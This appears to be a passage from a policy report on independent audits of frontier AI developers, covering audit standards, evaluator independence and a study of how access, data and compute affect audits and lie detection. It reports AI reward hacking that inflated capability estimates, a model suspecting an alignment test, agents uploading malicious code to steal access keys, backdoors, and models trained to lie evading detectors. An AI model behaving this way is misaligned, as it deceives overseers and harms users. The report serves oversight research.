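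One company's failure can also hurt more careful companies. After China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal, distrust spread to other producers and lasted for years. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation's leaders acted earlier, supporting the 1926 law that introduced some certification, because they believed that aeroplanes couldn't reach their commercial potential without it. AVERI would like AI companies to reach the same conclusion before a disaster.

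### Why would a developer agree to an audit?

Developers can decline an audit today, and their industry body prefers to keep some discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", to build confidence in safety claims and add independent methods and expertise. AVERI wants audits to become universal, so it needs other people to give developers strong reasons to accept them.

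Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Buyers could change this most directly by requiring audits. A hospital that can't test a frontier model itself could insist on an audited one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence.

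Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new and hard to price. The paper cites an underwriting standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Two of the paper's contributors work there, so they have a stake in the recommendation, although the reasoning is plausible.

The law could provide another incentive. Courts haven't settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying a frontier model, and a company with an audit on file would have evidence that it took care. If the audit was superficial, that could be bad for people the model harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warned that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Statutes that require audits would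 leave developers less choice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should qualify to do such work.

A developer may have a reason to hire an auditor but no reason to hire a strict one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They want private organisations to carry out most audits because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the companies. They also don't want one institution to have all the power over AI oversight. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators, which could weaken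 a developer's influence over an auditor it would otherwise choose and pay.

### AEF-1 and OpenAI's rules for evaluators

The assurance levels grade an audit's conclusions. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, applies to a single outside evaluation. Transluce describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and METR (2025) reported that METR staff had contributed to it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out AEF-1's conditions on access, resources, autonomy and transparency. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI gives its position in its terms for outside assessors, published two weeks before AEF-1, and in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026.

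| Subject | AEF-1 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries at minimum; ideally the model's internals | Release-ready models by default; more if the evaluation needs it; reasoning traces where necessary |
| Computing and time | Enough for repeated, exploratory and thorough testing | Some free model use; evaluators should report the budget |
| Autonomy | Evaluators control the scope, methods and presentation of results | Evaluators apply their own methods; OpenAI approves publications |
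| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods | Reports cover the claim, system, set-up, budget and validity checks, subject to confidentiality |
| Conflicts of interest | A check on employment; disclosure of ownership by competitors | Payment never depends on the results |

AEF-1's minimum of open-ended queries matters because an evaluator can't follow up a strange answer if it is limited to a fixed list of questions or if its computing budget runs out on the first round of tests. The evaluator's autonomy over presentation prevents a developer from insisting that a report open with favorable findings.

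OpenAI's right to approve publications fits that last requirement badly, even if the company checks only for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 lets most confidentiality obligations lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people may still be using the model.

The playbook deals mainly with what evaluators should do. They should specify whether they are estimating a model's best performance, testing its safeguards or comparing it with another model. They should also describe the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. In one UK government test of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. Reports should therefore present a score like this as a lower bound on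 the model's ability.

This is good advice and would make many reports easier to interpret, but a developer could endorse all of it and still give an evaluator only three days. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. Customers use Codex, so this makes sense as long as evaluators can also use their own harnesses.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's independence rules have large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, the company under evaluation offers an evaluator four times their salary, plus shares, before the report is finished. AEF-1 also requires disclosure if a competitor owns the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. A revised checklist could fix both problems fairly easily. Evaluators'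 fear of losing access to the next model is harder to remove while access depends on the developer's goodwill.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. A checklist might show that the joint test met good standards without showing whether Kenya could repeat it.

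### Is it too early for standards?

Results still depend heavily on how evaluators test a model, so a standard written now might make poor tests permanent. OpenAI's playbook contains strong evidence for this objection. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

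Apollo ran into a different problem when it told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in a control version. One auditor might call this result a pass and another inconclusive.

Government bodies haven't settled these questions either. AISI describes a meeting of government institutes where participants noted that evaluations don't always measure risk and left open how flexible a report template should be. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to draft a general framework for AI testing that doesn't prescribe methods, because they are changing too quickly.

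It is also unclear who would write the standards. For a 2024 report, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, gathered comments that described AI standards as immature and industry as dominant in setting them. The worry about industry dominance still applies, since OpenAI presents its own playbook as part of the groundwork for common standards in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

Supporters can reply that much of an audit doesn't depend on finding the best test. Auditors can use records and interviews to check whether staff ran the promised test on the version they shipped and reported every result. AEF-1's conditions on access, time and autonomy would also remain useful after today's tests are obsolete. Waiting is risky too. Brundage and colleagues expect early habits of access and disclosure to shape what regulators can later demand. Without a shared standard, developers'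 private contracts will set those habits.

This reply works well for a claim such as "the company followed its release rules", but less well for the claim that a model doesn't sabotage its users' work, because the evidence for that is only as good as the tests. The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. An auditor could honestly certify today that a developer ran its sabotage tests properly, but the certificate should add that nobody knows how much sabotage those tests would miss.

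## The case that nonprofits cannot hold AI companies to account

An honest certificate does little good if the company can ignore a bad one or stop letting the auditor in. Gyges thinks METR is in roughly that position at Anthropic. The essay asks whether METR is a meaningful check on the company, and its subtitle is "No." It came out on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei pledged to embed evaluators, and its argument has four premises:

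1. METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's staff, socially and professionally, to judge the company impartially.
2. METR has too few people to follow what a company of that size is doing.
3. METR relies on free services from AI companies and on donors with links to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges concludes that METR can't restrain Anthropic, and that METR's presence shouldn't make people feel safer. Most of the argument also applies to Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

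Gyges considers evaluators' closeness to AI companies the most serious problem and their lack of legal authority perhaps the least serious. The opposite order makes more sense. An evaluator with thousands of staff and no friends at Anthropic still couldn't make the company do anything, while a regulator with legal powers could be useful even if some of its examiners had friends there.

### Friends, colleagues and donors

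The best evidence that evaluators are close to AI companies is METR's own disclosure, in a report quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of the companies' staff. Bak-Coleman describes a revolving door between the industry and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and thinks the Forum's standard, AEF-1, is too lenient about evaluators' friends, relatives and colleagues. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

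Embedding auditors in AI companies could bring the two sides closer still. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Keeping auditors away from staff to protect their independence would therefore stop them from doing their work properly.

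METR's record provides some evidence against simple capture. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also said publicly that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One disagreement can't rule out subtler influence, such as on which questions METR thinks to ask.

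Gyges's argument about money is weaker. Gyges values METR's free use of AI companies' models at millions of dollars, and traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that METR would get the money, but admits having no proof. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

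### Six evaluators at a company of thousands

METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubted that more than a few of them worked on model evaluations. A month later, Anthropic let in a METR team of six, which is more than Gyges guessed, but Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website names 25 technical staff, so Anthropic alone may be taking up about a quarter of them, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI too.

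Whether six people are enough depends on the job. They can probably check one risk report by sampling the evidence behind it. They can't watch everything the company does, and Gyges doubts that METR could even keep a record of it. By Chiodo's demanding standard, an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. A frontier developer has specialists in training data, reinforcement learning, computing hardware, security and much else, so a team of six would leave some of that work unaudited.

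### Access that the company can withdraw

Outside safety testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate, as Axios noted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). METR's staff must know that Anthropic can throw them out, and Gyges expects this to make them more accommodating. Anthropic could have signed a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. It might have set a term of several years and required a good reason for ending it early.

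Anthropic has publicly promised METR continuing access, so revoking it would be embarrassing. This gives METR some protection against losing access, but less against Anthropic answering more slowly or sharing fewer files, which would attract much less attention.

Gyges argues that societies rarely let industries regulate themselves, except where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. American nuclear power is another exception. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants set up an industry institute to inspect one another. But a government regulator that can shut the plants down backs the institute, and METR has no comparable backing at Anthropic.

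### The critics of OpenAI's programme

Some critics of OpenAI's November programme want embedding to work. One is Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, who complained to NPR about the narrow access. According to a METR staff profile, Von Arx used to work there on adversarial stress-testing, and so comes from the same small field as the evaluators.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) examines hundreds of malicious packages that AI agents uploaded on 11 May to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The investigators believe the agents were internal to OpenAI. The agents tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw, but the investigators don't know whether the agents succeeded. Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and had no access to the agents' chains of thought.

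That experience helps explain what Von Arx wants from embedding. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Apollo, one of the four evaluators in the programme, has complained too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December). That is far narrower than the plan Apollo announced in November, which ran from training to internal use. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already said that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

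Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable. A separate dispute from October concerns how freely OpenAI's own staff can work with outsiders. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Jasmine Wang, who had co-led work on safety cases; and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo.

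OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the firings concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI called it a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision was unrelated to the researchers raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI's safety committees for clear internal procedures and the freedom to work with outside experts without fear. They wrote the letter more than a month before OpenAI announced its embedding programme, so it does not assess that programme.

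Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of self-policing. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the case matters for embedding evaluators in AI companies, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

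OpenAI could grant nearly all of these requests and still ignore whatever the evaluators found. Von Arx and Apollo want better access, while Gyges thinks no amount of access is enough if the company can take it away.

### Bank examiners and accountants

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors correctly describes where supervisors work, but their legal powers matter more for checking that a company keeps a promise to slow down. The table compares METR with supervisors and financial auditors in the United States.

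| | Bank supervisor | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Law requires an audit; the company hires the firm | Anthropic's pledge and a private agreement |
| Access to records | Can compel it | Can refuse to approve the accounts if records are missing | What Anthropic agrees to provide |
| Sanctions | Orders, fines, removal of managers | An unfavourable opinion | An unfavourable report |
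| Tenure | The bank can't dismiss the supervisor | The company can dismiss the firm, but must disclose this and hire another | Depends on Anthropic's consent |
| Publication | Examination findings mostly confidential | Opinion published with the accounts | Conclusions published, with redactions |

A bank supervisor can compel access, impose sanctions and stay when the bank wants it to leave. METR has none of these powers, though it has more freedom to tell the public what it found. Gyges slightly overstates the contrast by writing that regulators send bankers to prison, since supervisors can only refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

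Gyges goes further, calling the comparison a malicious lie and METR complicit for not correcting it. The accusation against METR is unfair. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR repeated the warning about oversight when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It would still help if METR said the same about the banking comparison.

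The accounting comparison is closer, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Gyges says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. US Securities and Exchange Commission rules bar auditors from owning shares in a client, and restrict audits where an auditor's spouse, live-in partner or close relative has an accounting or financial oversight job at the client. They don't specifically ban auditing friends or former flatmates, but they include a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's impartiality. METR's social ties could be a problem under that test. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a good way to find out.

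Evaluators set their own rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any that remain. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks clients for a market-rate fee, as an accounting firm would, and takes anyone with a financial interest off the evaluation. Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes their share of its revenue. METR is stricter about money than an ordinary accounting firm, but an accounting firm answers to a regulator that can punish it for breaking the rules.

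### How far the replies get

Supporters of voluntary evaluation can accept much of this criticism and still think the work worthwhile. Mowshowitz criticises the programme's limits but is glad that OpenAI let credible evaluators in without being forced to. According to NPR, METR's November report on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation, so a voluntary assessment can put outside pressure on a company. This argument disputes none of Gyges's four premises, only the conclusion that voluntary work achieves nothing. It fails if governments treat that work as a reason not to act, which doesn't seem to have happened so far. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

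Another reply is that evaluators can publish the limits of their work, so readers can discount it. In an invented example, a reader thinks a company's safeguards are equally likely to work or fail. A strict evaluator gives a clean report to 95% of working safeguards and 10% of failing ones, so a clean report raises the reader's confidence that the safeguards work from 50% to about 90%. A friendlier evaluator clears 95% of working safeguards and 60% of failing ones. Its clean report raises confidence to only about 61%, but its criticism would lower confidence to about 11%. Bad news from a friendly evaluator therefore deserves more attention than good news. By this reasoning, METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold carries more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

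Readers can make this adjustment only if they know the limits. Apollo Research secured the right to explain those limits, and METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss after Anthropic's redactions. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Publishing the limits can reduce false reassurance among careful readers, but it doesn't make evaluators more independent or numerous, or stop a company from withdrawing access.

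Gyges's point about access is the one legislation could answer. From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed the bill and that developers will have to publish summaries of the audits.

But the audits will cover compliance, and the developers who commission them could still pick lenient auditors. A legal requirement also won't produce more qualified auditors by itself. If several large developers need auditors in 2028, they may compete for the same few dozen specialists, many of whom already know the people they would be auditing.

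## How much access, data and computing an audit needs

An auditor with a legal mandate would still have to decide what to ask the developer for. Supporters of the five views on outside scrutiny disagree first about whether an auditor needs access to the inside of the model, and they have argued mostly from principle and from single cases. In November 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford addressed a small part of this dispute by measuring when more questions or more computing can make up for less access.

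### The argument that black-box access is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deep access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had only sent inputs and read outputs. Its authors include David Bau of NDIF and three members of Apollo Research, so some of them build the tools or do the work that deeper access would make possible.

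Their main objection is that auditors can try only a small fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they are unlikely to guess the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately planted in the model. Black-box tests can therefore reveal a fault but can't rule one out.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers topic by topic. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is evidence against pandering on all topics at once, though it may fail because it is a poor classifier.

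White-box access also makes attacks stronger. An auditor with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training, can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Outsiders can do some of this without the target model's weights. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

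Casper and colleagues add another category, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and internal test results. These help auditors trace a fault to the decision that caused it. To limit leaks, they propose giving auditors remote access similar to what NDIF provides for open models. They call deep access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", and warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades a regulator to stop looking.

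In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get and ask when more is necessary. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks for the developer, and measure what the system will do in use. That last advantage holds only if the developer passes on the model's real answers, a condition Cen later helped to test.

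### Three things that "access" can mean

An evaluator with full access to a model for two days may learn less than one with only a chat window for two months. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider access to the model, information about it, and time separately. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
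|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; chain of thought; training checkpoints; versions without safety training; filters on or off | System prompt; topics in the training data; list of safeguards and how well they work; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; sampling settings; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; tool settings | At least 20 business days |
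| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

These levels describe what an evaluator receives, while AVERI's assurance levels grade how far to trust the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. They think the Code requires at least AL1 and that developers could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI, which covers model internals, may have changed that.

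Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because an evaluator who has read the whole training set may still not find a backdoor through a chat window. But they also describe ways that more of one kind could partly make up for less of another. A developer in a hurry could share word probabilities, which give a precise estimate from fewer samples, and a developer worried about its trade secrets could give more access to the model and less to its documents. They don't measure how much any of these trades would help.

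### Measuring the exchange rate

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran audits in which they already knew the right answer, so that they could score the auditor. The "auditor" was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the job. The method has four steps:

1. Choose something to audit and a way to score the result.
2. Set a range for each of three resources. Access (ℓ) starts with the model's output, then adds its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input. Data (n) is the number of queries, and computing (p) is the number of parameters in the probe.
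3. Train and test the probe at every combination of the three, 64 times each, with different data and random starting points.
4. Join up the combinations that did equally well, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height.

Each line joins the combinations of ℓ, n and p that give the same audit quality, P(ℓ, n, p). Where a line runs from many queries and little access to few queries and much access, an auditor can trade one for the other without changing the audit's quality. Where the lines run parallel to the data axis, extra queries do not improve the audit.

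| | Fairness gap | Faked responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to some other input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
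| Probe parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | The first hidden layer |

### Fairness gaps and faked responses

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a bigger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and can be calculated from enough of them.

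The result for computing probably depends largely on the use of a neural network. A human auditor would just subtract one group's average from the other's, which requires neither a large probe nor access to the model's internals. If the model approves about half of each group, the difference has a standard error of about 0.10 after 100 queries and 0.01 after 10,000.

In the second task, the developer cheats by running the model on applicant B when an auditor asks about applicant A, then reporting the result as A's. To make the swap hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose as B the applicant most like A among those who got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe received A's details and what the model had computed for B.

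Given only the yes-or-no decision, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all the data and probe sizes, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still contains details of B that later layers have discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

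The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a cruder version, the researchers picked the nearest applicant with the opposite decision without matching the confidence. Those applicants were mostly borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, and an auditor could catch nearly every swap from the raw score alone.

The probe judged one response at a time, but a human auditor could put the same question to the public product through an ordinary account and compare the answers. The simulated developer, however, handed over B's genuine activations. A more determined developer might invent those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect several layers of consistent activations to be much harder to fake than a single answer.

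### Trading transcripts for a hidden layer

For the third task, the researchers used replies from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers by open-weight models. A user asks, for example, whether Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

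The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe. "Text" means the question and the reply, and "probabilities" means eight figures that summarise the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

| Model | Text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | Plus one hidden layer, 100 | Plus one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
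| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor negotiating with a developer might be offered 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. At that score, a probe shown one lie and one honest reply would pick the wrong one as the lie about 10 times in 100. The auditor would do slightly better with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, which gives 0.92, or about 8 mistakes in 100. With 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, the AUROC rises to 0.98, or about 2 mistakes in 100. So on average, having thirty times as much data helped slightly less than having one hidden layer, but having both was much better than having either alone.

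The average doesn't show how much the results differed between models. The hidden layer was far more valuable than the extra transcripts on Qwen, equally valuable on Gemma, and less valuable on Mistral. Four models are too few to predict which pattern a fifth would follow.

The 0.90 also depends on the word probabilities, so it isn't a black-box result. With text alone, the average was 0.86. Text and probabilities from 560 transcripts did about as well as text alone from 1,800, so an auditor who gets the probabilities needs only about a third as many transcripts.

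After the first hidden layer, each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access. Running all of the roughly 20,800 transcripts through the four models to record their activations took little computing, equivalent to one GPU running for 2.4 hours.

The developer in this example wouldn't have to reveal much about its model. The probes received each hidden layer compressed to 256 numbers per reply, so 100 replies come to 25,600 numbers per layer, from a model with tens of billions of weights. A rival probably couldn't rebuild the model from that. The auditor would still have to trust that the numbers were genuine, which was also a problem in the second task.

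Two features of the experiment make black-box auditing look weaker than it is. The probe used only word counts from the text, without word order, and had no way to look anything up. A person with an atlas could mark "Bishkek is not a city" as a lie without any access to the model, because nearly every wrong answer in this collection was a lie. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds on what an auditor with those resources could achieve. Hidden layers should matter more when the answer can't be looked up, for instance when an auditor wants to know what a model did during a task or what it is trying to do.

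The data may also have run out of variety. Each model had only about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe had been trained on every statement set aside for training, so the last thousand or so transcripts were new replies to statements already used. An auditor with 3,000 different statements might have got closer to the hidden-layer result.

### Unfamiliar lies

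A lie detector is not much use to an auditor if it works only on the kinds of lies its makers thought of. Goyal and colleagues tested the finished probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lies from the same collection. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the others. A dash means the collection has no such lies for that model.

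| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it doesn't know the answer, to a user who plans harm | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Picks a different answer from its usual one, for such a user | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes its own character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the changed answers in the second row, Llama's probe scored 0.57 with text and probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47, and Qwen's hardly changed. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 raised the hidden-layer probes' scores by about 0.05 on familiar lies but lowered them by 0.015 to 0.028 on average on unfamiliar ones. For some models and kinds of lie, though, the extra data helped.

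The likely reason is overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues call this explanation plausible but didn't test it. A hidden layer gives a probe many more quirks to learn than eight figures about word probabilities do. One possible quirk is a trace of the order to deceive, since the researchers recorded the activations with the hidden instruction in place. A probe could score very well by detecting that order without learning anything about lying. The conversations about harmful questions contained no such order. Llama's probe held up best when the model misdescribed its own character, where the instructions can again tell it to lie.

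Some of the fall may come from the test. The changed answers are single letters, while the probes were trained on whole sentences. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have also found unreliable labels in the part of Liars' Bench about harmful questions.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and checked that the belief showed up in the model's reasoning. Three detectors that use activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie. Their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

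Another language model that read only the chain of thought scored 0.82. That score overstates how well the method works in general, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Still, the most useful signal here was one that a developer can share quite easily, since Charnock and colleagues place the chain of thought in their lowest access level and activations in their highest. Ranking access from black-box to white-box is a poor guide to which kind will help with a given question.

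### What each view can take from the numbers

The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks have only five inputs and 865 parameters each, and their data is synthetic. The third task uses real language models, but they are well behind the frontier, and the study covers only one kind of audit on them. The deepest access tested was to activations. The study left out gradients, fine-tuning, training data and documents, which account for most of the reasons Casper and colleagues gave for wanting deep access. A probe also can't follow up a strange answer or ask an engineer what happened. Goyal and colleagues mention an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team limited to ordinary queries missed, but none of their three tasks resembles that search.

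The study was possible only because anybody can record every layer of an open-weight model, a point that supporters of public tools can cite. Researchers can use such models to work out what to demand for closed ones, but the numbers may not carry over. With a small probe, the score from text alone ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a requirement that suits one model could be too weak for another.

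The fairness result is encouraging for people who investigate without permission. Given enough queries, they can probably measure unequal treatment as well as an insider could. They are also somewhat protected against faked responses, because a developer can't easily give an auditor special answers without knowing which customer is the auditor. But ordinary accounts don't give them access to a model's hidden layers, and for Qwen, nothing they could have collected in this experiment came close to replacing that access.

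Signals from inside the model helped with both the faked responses and the lies, which gives some support to embedding auditors at the developer. In the lie task, however, nearly all the benefit came from one layer, and a developer could provide that layer's signals through an interface without having auditors on site. The stronger reasons for embedding concern training records, incident reports and conversations with staff, which the study doesn't address.

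Brundage and colleagues expect access to a model's internals to matter more as black-box methods reach their limits. The measurements suggest that how much access an audit needs depends on the claim. An auditor with thousands of queries and no other access could support a narrow claim about fairness but couldn't tell whether the developer had swapped the answers. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing together for each kind of audit. A certificate that relies on a lie detector should also state which kinds of lies it was tested on, because the probes did badly on new kinds.

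Sceptics will be least persuaded that an exchange rate leaves room to negotiate, because a company that refuses to share activations can also refuse extra queries, and a nonprofit has little to bargain with. The study takes the auditor's resources as given, so it does not address this objection. Sceptics can also cite the score of 0.50, which shows how completely a dishonest developer could fool an auditor who sees only the answers the developer chooses to pass on. But activations made the same cheating easier to detect, which is a reason for legislators to require access to them.

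## Whether looking inside a model finds what testing its behaviour misses

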